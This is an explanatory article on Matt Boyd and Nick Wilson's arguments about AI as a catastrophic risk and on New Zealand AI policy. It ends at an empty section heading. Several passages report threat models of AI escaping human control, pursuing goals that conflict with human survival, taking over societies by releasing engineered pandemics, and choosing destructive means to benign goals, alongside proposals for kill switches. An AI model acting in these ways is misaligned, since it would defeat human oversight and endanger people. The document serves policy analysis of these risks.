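# Matt Boyd on AI regulation and policy in New Zealand since ChatGPT

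## Who is Matt Boyd, and what had he said about AI before ChatGPT?

Matt Boyd is a New Zealand researcher who studies catastrophes that could overwhelm a country, including extreme pandemics, nuclear war and disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. His usual co-author is Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, Wellington. They first set out their views on AI policy in 2017, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought AI regulation to wide public attention.

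Boyd holds a PhD in philosophy and owns a research company, Adapt Research Ltd, according to his 2020 paper with Wilson, *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*. He is also chair and executive director of a charitable trust, Islands for the Future of Humanity, which aims to teach the public, businesses and government about catastrophic risks through free webinars, talks and a library of resilience information. The trust's Charities Register entry, *Islands for the Future of Humanity*, lists a registration date of October 2024, three officers and an income of NZ$2,000 for the year to March 2025.

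Wilson has a background as a public health physician and has worked on tobacco control and chronic disease. According to the University of Otago, his research now centres on catastrophic risks, chiefly severe pandemics and nuclear war. AI is a small part of the pair's work. The university lists more than ten research articles by them from 2023 to 2026, on topics such as frost-resistant crops, farm fuel and Covid-19 mortality, and none has AI in its title.

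Boyd and Wilson have published long policy arguments in *Policy Quarterly*, a journal from Victoria University of Wellington, and shorter commentaries in the Public Health Expert Briefing. The Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) launched the Briefing in February 2023 to replace Otago's Public Health Expert blog. A philanthropic endowment funds the centre. Wilson co-directs it and is editor-in-chief of the Briefing. Their first Briefing after ChatGPT, *The need for long-term thinking* (2023), by Wilson, Boyd and colleagues, listed out-of-control AI alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

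Boyd also writes a blog under the name Adapt Research and appears in the New Zealand media. BusinessDesk's *Business of Tech podcast* introduced him as one of the country's few researchers of threats to humanity's future. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, the blog carried a round-up of his recent podcast, radio and conference talks, including one on global catastrophic and existential risks.

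### Terms

A global catastrophic risk is a threat that could seriously harm human wellbeing across the world, such as nuclear war or an extreme pandemic. An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2018), Boyd and Wilson gave asteroid impacts, synthetic bioweapons and "superintelligent artificial intelligence run amok" as examples. By 2020 they put AI in both categories because some of its dangers would severely damage human wellbeing without ending humanity, and a few might end it.

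Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The term came into wide use only that year. Boyd and Wilson's earlier articles discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across tasks. In 2020 they described AGI as only theoretical.

### The 2017 article

Boyd and Wilson (2017), in *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, began by criticising New Zealand's own documents on AI. The Institute of Directors had published a survey of AI with the law firm Chapman Tripp, *Determining our future* (2016), and had called for a high-level working group. Boyd and Wilson supported that call but found little in the survey about threats to freedom and autonomy, social power or autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment wanted to "accelerate the safe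 adoption of AI technologies" and promote the country as a test bed for emerging ones. Boyd and Wilson judged the government "strikingly upbeat" and thought that official reports with so little detail on risk gave a false sense of security.

They then described four risks that key New Zealand policy documents had not yet covered in detail.

One concern was bias and injustice. The government already used a large research database, the Integrated Data Infrastructure, to predict which groups of people would need social assistance. Boyd and Wilson asked whether a human would stay in the loop once such a system proved more reliable than an official, and who would be liable when the system and the official disagreed.

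They also feared that AI would come to dominate media discourse. A security company had estimated that $200,000 could buy enough fake news and fake social media activity to provoke real protests over an invented issue. They argued that AI could do the same far more efficiently and tailor the message to each reader's psychology.

On work, they foresaw mass unemployment alongside a technologically literate minority with unprecedented wealth, and raised a universal basic income as one possible remedy.

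They list autonomous weapons that are hard to switch off as a security and existential risk, along with AI that interferes with power grids, food supply chains or quarantine systems over the internet. They also say a very competent AI might choose a destructive method to reach a benevolent goal.

Little of this was original. The existential scenarios came largely from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The forecast that systems more capable than humans at most tasks were "more probable than not within 20–30 years" also came partly from him, and rested on a survey of experts. The pair's own contribution was to compare New Zealand's policy papers with the international literature and list what the policy papers lacked.

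### Work for the AI Forum

In 2019 the AI Forum of New Zealand, an association that brings together business, academia, government and citizens to promote AI, paid Boyd to contribute research and writing to its publications, as he and Wilson declared in their 2020 article. The Forum's *Towards Our Intelligent Future* (2019), a national AI roadmap, lists him among its contributors, and he did the research for a companion volume, *Artificial Intelligence for Health in New Zealand*. That September he also spoke in a session on ethical and regulatory challenges at a workshop on AI, according to the programme from the University of Otago (2019).

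The health volume has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Forum projected that AI would bring the health system more than NZ$700 million in value and savings by 2026. It also asked the government for quality standards and a regulatory framework for AI in healthcare, and noted that no regulation then covered decision-support software. But that request was in a list of actions that came from the accounting firm PwC, so it is weak evidence of Boyd's personal position.

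The money is worth bearing in mind when reading the 2020 article, in which the pair called the Forum's roadmap the most comprehensive report on AI in New Zealand to date. But the money gives no reason to suspect them of exaggerating the danger, because the Forum aimed to supply arguments against "AI doomsayers", as the pair had noted in 2017.

### The 2020 article

By February 2020, Boyd and Wilson thought the public sector had begun to address bias, jobs and harmful online content. Stats NZ, the statistics agency, had assessed the government's own algorithms. The Productivity Commission was studying automation, and New Zealand had initiated the Christchurch Call, an international pledge against violent extremist content online. So they described six larger dangers for which they saw no adequate policy response.

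The first was the erosion of democracy. They conceded that changing minds is difficult, but argued that AI can do harm without it, because synthetic text and video can confuse a debate until voters can no longer tell a real movement from a fake one, or news from state propaganda. They said recommendation algorithms amplify the effect, and cited modelling in which such algorithms stop a population from converging on agreed beliefs.

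A democracy might also drift into totalitarianism. Facial recognition, emotion detection and the mass collection of personal data leave people little privacy, and people without privacy tend to keep their dissent to themselves. This makes it harder to form activist groups or blow the whistle on an employer or public institution.

They worried less about a wrong command to a robot army in a conflict between states than about weapons going out of control. They compared this risk to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when by their account trading algorithms wiped 9% off the Dow Jones index in 30 minutes. A swarm of autonomous drones could go wrong as fast. They also cited an argument about nuclear deterrence from Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nuclear states rely on hidden submarines to strike back after an attack. If AI could find those submarines by analysing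 satellite images and ocean sensor data, a rival might believe it could strike first and escape retaliation.

AI could also make other catastrophes worse, for instance by speeding up the biotechnology behind an engineered pandemic. The last two items on the list were AGI and risks that nobody had yet identified.

The evidence for these scenarios is uneven. The pair could cite actual events for disinformation and cyber-attacks, including a fraud in which criminals cloned a chief executive's voice, but relied on analogy and expert opinion for drone swarms and AGI. They acknowledged that they did not know which AI risks would matter most, or whether AI was the most important risk at all.

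They partly foresaw where the technology was heading. Their examples of rapid progress included GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had at first held back as "too dangerous to make public". Yet in the same article, published less than three years before ChatGPT's release, they wrote that concerns about AGI were "not particularly pressing now", and cited a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. They asked policymakers to at least decide when to start thinking about AGI, and which signals should make them start sooner.

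### The rules in force when ChatGPT appeared

New Zealand had no AI statute at the end of 2022, and still had none when the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor reviewed the position in mid-2023. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the country's approach as still light touch. General law applied to AI: the Privacy Act, the Human Rights Act, the Fair Trading Act and the Harmful Digital Communications Act, together with the Crown's obligations under te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty with Māori. Clyde & Co's *Unravelling the AI privacy puzzle in Aotearoa* (2023) noted that there was no national AI strategy either, although the government had adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

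The general laws were weak in areas that mattered to Boyd and Wilson's argument. According to the Chief Science Advisor's office, fines under the Privacy Act were capped at NZ$10,000, compared with €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is greater, in the European Union. Someone who had suffered serious harm could in theory obtain up to NZ$350,000, but nobody ever had. Claimants also had to show harm to an individual, which is hard when the damage is to an institution, as when targeted messaging is used to sway an election. No New Zealand law dealt with lethal autonomous weapons.

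The only policy specific to the field was the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, a voluntary set of commitments for government agencies. It launched in July 2020 with 21 signatories (Bushell-Embling, 2020, *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter*). According to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, signatories must rate their algorithms by the likelihood and impact of unintended harm. Where the risk is high, they agree to explain in plain language how the algorithm informs decisions, manage bias, and give people a way to challenge the result.

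In June 2019, officials listed a mandated action plan among the possibilities, according to a paper on data.govt.nz, but a later paper on the site recommended a voluntary charter with training for the workforce. Also in 2019, a team led from the University of Otago and funded by the Law Foundation proposed a new regulator to oversee the government's algorithms, according to the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*. The charter did not bind private companies or address large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

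### What the two articles had asked for

In 2017 Boyd and Wilson urged five actions on New Zealand policymakers:

- Research the risks and impact of AI, including its ethical, social and psychological effects, perhaps with money from the government's $410 million Strategic Science Investment Fund.
- Inform and engage the public, for example by teaching digital ethics in schools.
- Produce clear recommendations, by reviewing existing policy, borrowing from abroad and writing new policy where needed.
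- Take a global lead, by supporting a single world body on AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
- Maintain a vision of New Zealand as an equal society with a right to truthful information and protection from weapons of mass destruction.

These are mostly requests to study, consult and advocate, and the pair named no agency to carry them out. In 2020, because it was unclear who in government was responsible for anticipating such threats, Boyd and Wilson asked for a dedicated unit to be formed at once in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the foreign ministry or the business ministry. It would have some independence from ministers' short-term concerns and employ AI engineers, biotechnology experts, historians, social scientists and ethicists. They suggested spending about 0.01% of GDP, or roughly $25 million in the first year, on analysing AI and other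 catastrophic risks together.

They justified the sum as insurance for future New Zealanders. In their 2018 article, Boyd and Wilson had estimated that about 75 trillion lives might be at stake, assuming a steady population of six million for the billion years that Earth may stay habitable. The figure depends entirely on how much one values people who do not yet exist, and the two men wanted the government to ask the public about that before relying on any such calculation.

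Boyd and Wilson wanted New Zealand to join the international AI panel that France and Canada were setting up. In *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers* (2020), they added that member states should press the United Nations to act on AI much as it already did on nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

They wrote only briefly about regulation. In 2017 they wrote that the private sector needed it too, but didn't say what it should contain. In 2020 they rejected reliance on technology developers' own ethics policies and argued that matters essential to sustaining civilisation belong in law. They said the government could regulate certain technologies, certify developers, ban practices such as AI that impersonates humans, monitor progress and fund safety research. They offered these as options and didn't develop any of them. Neither article proposes an AI act or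 an AI regulator, or mentions a Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks, the independent watchdog that Boyd and Wilson have proposed elsewhere.

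## Why do Boyd and Wilson count AI as a catastrophic risk?

Boyd and Wilson argue that AI could cause a global catastrophe or make another one worse. They consider the chance of this in any one year low but the potential loss immense. They say that governments concentrate on the next few years and so neglect such threats. They conclude that New Zealand should act now.

Since ChatGPT appeared, Boyd and Wilson have made this argument mainly in commentaries that cover several catastrophes together. Boyd has written more specifically about AI in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about the most effective ways of doing good. Their 2020 article appears to be their last one wholly about AI. A later post on the Adapt Research blog, about a risk assessment by the American research organisation RAND, treats AI as one of six threats. The abstract of their 2025 *Policy Quarterly*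 article lists nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions and bioengineered pandemics as global hazards, but not AI.

### Short-term government and Ord's estimates

Wilson, Boyd and three colleagues made the general argument most fully in an early 2023 Briefing for the PHCC. Most of it concerns everyday policy. Councils had allowed building on land prone to floods and slips, drinking water systems were decades out of date, and tobacco control had lagged although smoking killed around 5,000 New Zealanders a year. Before Covid-19, governments had ignored expert warnings about gaps in the country's pandemic plans. The government also kept almost all of its national risk register secret, so outsiders could not check its list of major threats or its estimates of their likelihood and impact.

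These examples support the claim that New Zealand governments react late to problems they already know about, but none of them concerns AI. The evidence for neglect of AI in particular is still Boyd and Wilson's reading of official papers in 2017 and 2020.

Wilson, Boyd and their colleagues relied on Toby Ord for the size of the danger. Ord is an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century. They listed his main threats in order of probability: AI that escapes human control, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and ecological degradation, with the last three at a similar level. They also cited his estimate of about one in six for all risks together, which he compares to Russian roulette. They called that number "extremely uncertain" and thought it might be too low, partly because of recent progress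 in AI, such as a program that combined a language model with strategic reasoning to play the board game Diplomacy.

The Briefing does not include Ord's figure for AI alone, which is 1 in 10 according to a reader's comment under the forum post *Are we already past the precipice*. The same comment gives his figures for nuclear war and climate change as 1 in 1,000 each. AI therefore makes up more than half of his total. Spread evenly over a hundred years, 10% is about 0.1% a year, but this is a simplification because the danger would depend on when very capable systems arrive.

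Even a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe might matter to a government. If the catastrophe killed everyone in a country of about five million people, that chance would amount to 5,000 expected deaths a year, roughly the toll Wilson, Boyd and their colleagues gave for smoking, though they did not make this calculation themselves. If Ord's figure is ten times too high, the expected toll falls to 500, and nobody has the data to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

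The calculation counts only people alive today. Boyd and Wilson had earlier included trillions of future lives in their calculations, but in 2023 they and their colleagues suggested that it might be more useful to start with the living. The median New Zealander was 37 and could expect to live roughly another 50 years, and a one-year-old might live another hundred. A government that planned over that child's lifetime would have to consider nearly all the major known threats.

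The probabilities are the weakest part of the argument. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from records of past fires, but human extinction has no such record. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that extinction would take events that have been very rare or have never happened, so any estimate is deeply uncertain. Polling experts doesn't solve this problem. The forum essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that many experts can share the same biases, and that their agreement is a poor substitute for evidence.

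Ord's ranking also covers only threats to humanity's survival, while a national planner has to consider lesser catastrophes too. The commenter who summarised his figures said the ones for nuclear war and climate change were low because Ord thinks people would survive both. The order may be different for catastrophes that stop short of extinction. The Briefing cites estimates of 0.3% to 3% a year for nuclear war, which is 3 to 30 times the yearly figure for AI. Ord's estimates therefore give New Zealand a reason to include AI in its plans, but little reason to put it ahead of nuclear war.

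### AI as a risk factor

In a forum comment, Boyd wrote that AI and nuclear weapons interact in ways that need not involve AGI. He thought that "many (most?)" routes from AI to extinction pass through other disasters, such as a pandemic, nuclear war, war between great powers, or the failure of global infrastructure or food production. He wanted people to hedge by working on those disasters too, in case attempts to make AI safe fail.

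In this account, AI is a risk factor, meaning it makes other catastrophes more likely or worse, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. Boyd compared it to nuclear weapons research. The research itself does not kill everyone, but it could lead to a war whose smoke blocks the sun, followed by crop failure, famine, disease and further fighting.

Others expect AI to destroy humanity directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent American writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* magazine that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. In his account, the AI would kill people because its goals conflicted with human survival, without needing a war between states. An engineered virus could be the weapon in either account.

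They differ most over what would protect people. Food stocks, local fuel and closed borders could carry an island country through a war or pandemic that AI had helped to start, but would do little against an AI that went on looking for survivors. Boyd and Wilson's work on resilience is therefore much more useful if Boyd is right about the routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (2026), Boyd and Wilson argue similarly that different disasters tend to do their damage through common pathways, such as lost sunlight, broken infrastructure or disease, so one well-chosen measure can cover several of them.

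Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, discusses a related distinction, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's division of AI risks into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, caused by agents with central control over the means. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. Boyd's view has elements of both, because a nuclear war would be abrupt, but AI might contribute to it by gradually weakening stability between rival states.

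His account also doesn't fit well with the Briefing's figure, Ord's 10%. That estimate is for AI whose goals conflict with those of humans, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's scenario than to Boyd's. Anyone who sees AI mainly as a risk factor needs a different estimate, and can't add the danger from AI to the dangers from pandemics and war without counting some deaths twice.

### Both sides of the Munk Debate

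On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion against Yann LeCun of Meta and the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell. The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion at the start and 92% said they might change their minds.

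Boyd found the debate "an unhelpful mess" and explained why in a comment on Byrnes's *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023). He thought people who warn of extinction had failed for years to describe how it would happen. He wrote that to an outsider they still sounded like "exponential curve, panic panic, [waves hands] boom!" In his view, Bengio and Tegmark had tried to avoid that style but ended up vague. He wanted clear scenarios that showed the public, step by step, how AI leads to disaster.

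Boyd was just as critical of Mitchell. He thought she either did not know the main arguments or refused to engage with them, and that her case showed the defensiveness of scientists who feel threatened by regulation. He wrote that communities, not scientists, decide policy. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who had written the post, replied that Mitchell certainly knew the arguments because she had discussed them in a magazine article.

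Byrnes also doubted that detailed scenarios work in a debate. He preferred to argue that companies are on course to build enormous numbers of AIs that can do everything people can, and that nobody has a great plan for checking whether those AIs have our interests at heart. He thought this should at least put extinction "on the table as a possibility". Another commenter understood him to be worried that an audience will pick holes in any specific story, and asked what the alternative was, since telling people that a clever AI will find a way is unconvincing. Boyd has the stronger argument for New Zealand's purposes, because officials need a specific scenario before they can estimate a disaster's impact or decide what to stockpile.

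The same commenter argued that the public cares little whether AI kills all of humanity or 1% of it. Boyd agreed completely and said that advocates should put their resources into catastrophic risk. He thought a few worked examples of how AI could kill 1% of people would be enough to prompt new institutions, regulation, research funding and international cooperation, and that work on extinction could be part of that larger effort. In his view, talking only about extinction alienates too many people, while focusing on bias and injustice leaves out the worst outcomes. In another comment, he urged everyone who saw AI as the most pressing issue to answer a United Nations call for papers on AI governance.

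### Aschenbrenner's essays

Boyd is concerned about AI but does not accept every dramatic forecast about it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AGI could arrive within a few years and urging the United States to build huge computing clusters and keep its AI secrets from rivals. Boyd commented that the essays had a "propaganda (marketing) tone" and a somewhat naive worldview. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner wanted taxpayers' money for AI infrastructure and had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and he thought the timing was probably not a coincidence. He recommended also reading work by sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

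Boyd criticised Aschenbrenner's tone and motive. He did not say which of Aschenbrenner's technical claims were wrong, or when he himself expected AGI.

### The government's report on hazards

A draft long-term insights briefing in August 2025 gave an indication of whether officials shared these concerns. Department heads must publish such a briefing on future risks and opportunities every three years, independently of ministers. The Ministry for the Environment wrote the draft, *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), jointly with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It concentrated on earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, storms, pandemics and solar storms.

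Officials discussed AI in the document, but not as a possible source of catastrophe. They warned that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so a failure anywhere in the chain would affect New Zealand. They also wrote that AI amplifies misinformation, which could disrupt emergency responses, and included a section on technology and AI as aids to resilience.

Wilson, Kerr and Boyd made that complaint in *New government document on hazards*, a Briefing from the same month. They praised the draft's call to prevent disasters instead of reacting to them, then listed four major omissions, with AI first. Citing an editorial in *Nature*, they named robot armies, cyber-attacks and interference with the systems that control nuclear weapons as dangers. They also cited a 2025 RAND report in warning that AI might eventually take over human societies, for instance by releasing several bioengineered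 pandemics at once. So Boyd has not ruled out AI causing a disaster directly, even if he thinks other routes are more common.

They also listed pandemics separately. They wrote that advances in AI and biotechnology together had raised the risk of extremely severe engineered pandemics, and that the draft had not adequately described this change. AI is a risk factor here in Boyd's sense, because people already face the danger of a deliberate outbreak and AI could make one easier to cause or harder to survive.

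As evidence of likelihood, Wilson and colleagues noted that "some expert groups" rate AI catastrophes as more probable than other major types. They cited a forecasting tournament and an appeal for action that more than 350 AI experts had supported in 2023. The qualifier "some" is needed because AI specialists in the tournament rated the danger far higher than generalist forecasters with good track records did. The AI part of their Briefing is two short paragraphs and a graph. It lists disasters but does not include the step-by-step scenarios that Boyd had demanded after the Munk Debate.

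The final report came out in November 2025, and Parliament's Environment Select Committee examined it in February 2026. In it, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Ministry for the Environment divided national risks into 14 hazards and 11 security threats. They gave "disruption from new technologies like AI and biotechnology" as an example of a threat, but limited the report to hazards. The pages on AI are about its benefits, such as detecting tiny earthquakes, assessing damage from satellite images and helping rescuers hear people under rubble.

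Officials did address another of the four omissions, adding a passage on the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia, which caused famine in many parts of the world, and on the global cooling that such eruptions can cause. In April 2026 Boyd and Wilson called the final version much improved, but said that excluding security threats, while "understandable administratively", left an important analytical gap.

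They have a good point about the categories. The report defines hazards as non-malicious events and threats as malicious ones, and places AI with the threats. That suits a cyber-attack by a hostile state, but a faulty AI system that accidentally caused a disaster would be a hazard by the report's own definition.

### Is the danger credible?

Several New Zealand academics have questioned whether extreme risks deserve this attention. The Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023) collected their reactions to a British government summit that November. Albert Bifet, director of the AI Institute at the University of Waikato, sided with LeCun. He argued that scientists who warn of AI's dangers, such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, might inadvertently be helping companies that want to protect their business by banning open research, open-source code and open-access models. He added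 that fear of AI is old, noting that the writer Samuel Butler sent a warning to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863.

Jeremy Moses, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, also observed that much of the language of existential risk comes from people with a stake in the technology. His colleague Giulio Valentino Dalla Riva, a data scientist, was more afraid of surveillance software that stifles dissent than of "super-human robots". Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington supported the summit's focus on frontier AI, but worried more about the next five years than about AI taking over the world.

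Boyd could reply that a warning may be true no matter who profits from it. But he made a similar argument about motives when he criticised Aschenbrenner, so he can hardly dismiss the question of motive. He and Wilson sell no AI models, and they and their co-authors declared no competing interests in the early 2023 Briefing. They have a different kind of interest, since Boyd's company and charity both work on catastrophic risk.

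Boyd has already answered the charge that extreme risks distract from present ones. He wrote in the Munk Debate discussion that people in 1990 could care about deadly air pollution, 1.5 degrees of warming and 6 degrees of warming at the same time. He and Wilson also included surveillance that silences dissent among their six dangers in 2020, so they agree with Dalla Riva about that danger.

Bifet's worry about openness is harder to answer. Much of what Boyd wants, such as risk assessment and secure supplies of food and fuel, would not restrict research. But if AI can help someone engineer a pandemic, a freely downloadable model may do so, and its developer cannot recall it. Limiting open release is an obvious response. Bifet's objection is therefore strongest in the case of engineered pandemics, the scenario that Boyd and his colleagues have emphasized most.

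More recent expert opinion supports Boyd's view, with qualifications. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 AI experts that the university ran with MIT FutureTech, a research group. The experts rated 24 types of risk in three anonymous rounds. They judged that 18 of them each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts, and that five still do if governments and companies adopt practical safeguards.

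A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, some twenty times Ord's yearly figure. The survey cannot confirm Ord's estimate of existential risk because it also counted smaller catastrophes. Its threshold was more than a million deaths, losses above US$100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, and a single severe hurricane can cost US$100 billion. The survey fits Boyd's emphasis better, because the experts put cyber-attacks and weapons development among their top priorities, and in both cases AI adds to an existing danger. Their answers are still opinions, and people who specialise in AI risk may be more likely than other scientists to rate it highly.

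## What did they ask the government to do, and which overseas models did they cite?

Since ChatGPT appeared, Boyd and Wilson have mainly asked the government to assess catastrophic risks more openly and to prepare the country to survive them. Few of their proposals are about AI itself. The overseas models they cite most are the United Kingdom's public risk register and a US law that ordered an assessment of six global threats.

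### Has Boyd asked for rules on AI?

Boyd has not called for licences for AI developers, safety tests before a model's release, liability rules or an AI safety institute in any known text since ChatGPT appeared. He came closest to licensing in 2020, when he and Wilson mentioned certifying developers as one option. All his known articles wholly about AI predate ChatGPT. One of them, the Adapt Research blog post *A response to the AI Forum NZ's 'Shaping a Future New Zealand'* (2018), praised the Forum's report and compared AI to the Wild West because so much about it was unknown.

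In the early 2023 Briefing for the PHCC, Wilson, Boyd and colleagues asked for "work on assessing the risks of AI". They listed this alongside nuclear disarmament, a better bioweapons convention and stronger action on climate change. They did not say which agency should do the work, what it would cost or what methods to use. Boyd and Wilson had been more specific in 2020, when they proposed a dedicated unit and suggested a budget.

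They came closest to AI rules in a table. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, took a list of 14 slow-building global stresses from the Cascade Institute, a research group, and matched each with possible effects on New Zealand and possible responses. One of the stresses is the spread of AI. The effects they feared were sudden failures across electricity, communications, transport and finance, a loss of human decision-making, and irreversible social changes such as totalitarian surveillance. In response, they suggested that New Zealand could:

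- research how AI will change society and how to make it safer
- develop "AI governance frameworks"
- keep humans in charge of critical systems, with "kill switches"
- invest in its own technological capabilities
- build modular systems that do not all fail at once
- use AI to look for solutions to complex problems.

A kill switch would let the operator of a power grid, for example, disconnect a faulty AI system and keep the grid running without it. A rule requiring one would suit New Zealand because it would apply to whoever uses the AI. The government's AI strategy, from the business ministry MBIE, favours adopting AI for practical uses over building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Compulsory tests before release would therefore affect few local developers, and foreign companies might keep their models out of such a small market.

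But Boyd and Wilson did not propose a law on kill switches, and a "governance framework" could be anything from a voluntary charter to a statute. A note under their table described its contents as illustrative and said that much more work was needed. Andrew Lensen, the AI lecturer who had backed the British summit's focus on frontier AI, has called more specifically for an AI institute with a mandate to oversee the use of AI in New Zealand (quoted in Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*).

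### Boyd's appeal for UN submissions

In 2023, Boyd urged forum readers to each answer the United Nations call for papers with their best solution in 2,000 words by 30 September. He hoped the world would come to govern AI alongside biological and nuclear weapons, and thought this small task might achieve a lot.

This comparison goes further than the one he and Wilson made in 2017, when they wanted a world body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews evidence but has no power over anyone. Treaties on biological and nuclear weapons restrict what states may do. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Boyd made the comparison in a short forum comment, not a detailed proposal, and did not say which arrangement he preferred for AI.

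International rules would still make sense for New Zealand, because it has a vote at the United Nations but no authority over developers in California or China. The early 2023 Briefing also cited the country's credibility on nuclear disarmament.

### A Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks

Boyd and Wilson have worked out this proposal more fully than any other. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, began with the failures of planning before Covid-19 and derived seven features that a body responsible for extreme risks should have:

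- **Anticipatory:** it looks for threats before they occur and imagines the worst outcome. New Zealand's pandemic plans had considered only influenza.
- **Central:** it compares all extreme risks with one another, because every department thinks its own are important.
- **Coordinating:** it works across departments and industries, and with other countries.
- **Apolitical:** its priorities do not change with each election.
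- **Transparent:** outsiders can check its assessments.
- **Adaptive:** it changes its methods as technology changes.
- **Accountable:** someone answers for each risk, including to people not yet born.

They then compared eight possible bodies. They preferred an independent commissioner, similar to the existing Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who would work with a select committee of MPs. The office would have guaranteed funding and a legal duty to report. It would rank risks, search for neglected ones, test existing plans and help department heads with their long-term insights briefings. Boyd and Wilson saw drawbacks in each of the alternatives:

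| Alternative | Main drawback, according to Boyd and Wilson |
|---|---|
| Risk team in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Secretive, and politicians could use it for their own ends |
| Select committee alone | Inherently political, and Parliament has made too little use of experts |
| Commission, like the Climate Change Commission | Too far from the centre of government, which could ignore it |
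| Team under the Chief Science Advisor | Its focus may shift with each new adviser or government |
| Ministry for the Future | Its minister would probably constrain it |
| Office of the Auditor-General | Extreme risk would be one task among many |
| Futures advisers in every ministry | Familiar issues could crowd out new ones such as existential risk |

The comparison is a little unfair. Boyd and Wilson judged several alternatives on how they had worked in practice, but gave the commissioner credit for features it could have "by design". They criticised a commission because governments could ignore its advice, yet acknowledged that the environment commissioner seems to have the same problem. They also accepted that other bodies could work with the right design.

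Little of the article is about AI, which Boyd and Wilson listed among more than a dozen global risks. They also criticised *Uncertain but Inevitable*, a 2021 report by the former chief science adviser Peter Gluckman and Anne Bardsley, for leaving out AI whose goals conflict with human goals.

The commissioner might not give AI much attention either. Boyd and Wilson wanted the office to rank each risk by how much harm New Zealand could avoid in an average year. AI could rank low even if it is very dangerous, because New Zealand can do little to stop a foreign laboratory from losing control of a model. Their examples of threats the country is well placed to survive were pandemics, biological weapons, and the cold, dark years that could follow a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

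In 2025 they suggested a chief risk officer as another possibility. In a May 2026 press release on Scoop, *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd asked for a "Parliamentary Commissioner for Catastrophic Risk" to check whether the country is prepared for the next crisis as well as how it coped with the last one.

### A public risk register

By 2021 New Zealand's secret national risk register apparently covered 42 risks, including natural hazards, malicious threats and economic crisis. After the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks, officials released a partial summary of its terrorism entry in response to a media request. They rated the threat "very high", but Boyd and Wilson could not tell how they had rated it before the attacks.

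The pair want the government to publish most of the register and withhold only highly sensitive details, such as those that would expose security weaknesses. They argue that once a government has announced a risk, it must either deal with it or openly accept it.

The United Kingdom already publishes such a register. The 2023 edition, published on 4 August, covers 89 threats and is meant mainly for practitioners, businesses and academics, according to Adapt Research. Boyd and Wilson had criticised the register as it stood in 2021 because it mentioned AI once in passing, included nuclear attack but not the nuclear winter that might follow, and did not rank risks by expected loss.

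In 2025 they added that national risk assessments usually fail to justify basic assumptions, such as how far ahead to look. A disaster with a constant 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of happening within two years, but nearly a 40% chance within 50. Officials who looked only two years ahead could therefore leave out an AI catastrophe that would be prominent in a 50-year assessment, even if everyone agreed on the yearly probability.

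New Zealand could cheaply copy the format of the British register, but it would need its own entries because its greatest weakness is its dependence on distant trade. A commentary from the Public Health Communication Centre also called for a single national assessment of security threats and all other major risks. This would help with AI, which officials left out of their 2025 report on hazards because they now class it as a security threat.

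By 2026 Boyd wanted two further lists. A National Vulnerability Register would list what could disable the country's critical systems, whatever the cause, and a National Mitigation Register would give the cost of fixing each weakness. The press release mentions cyber-attacks that disable the power grid, but not AI. With lists like these, officials would not have to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can do well, but they might never examine AI.

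### The US Act and the RAND assessment

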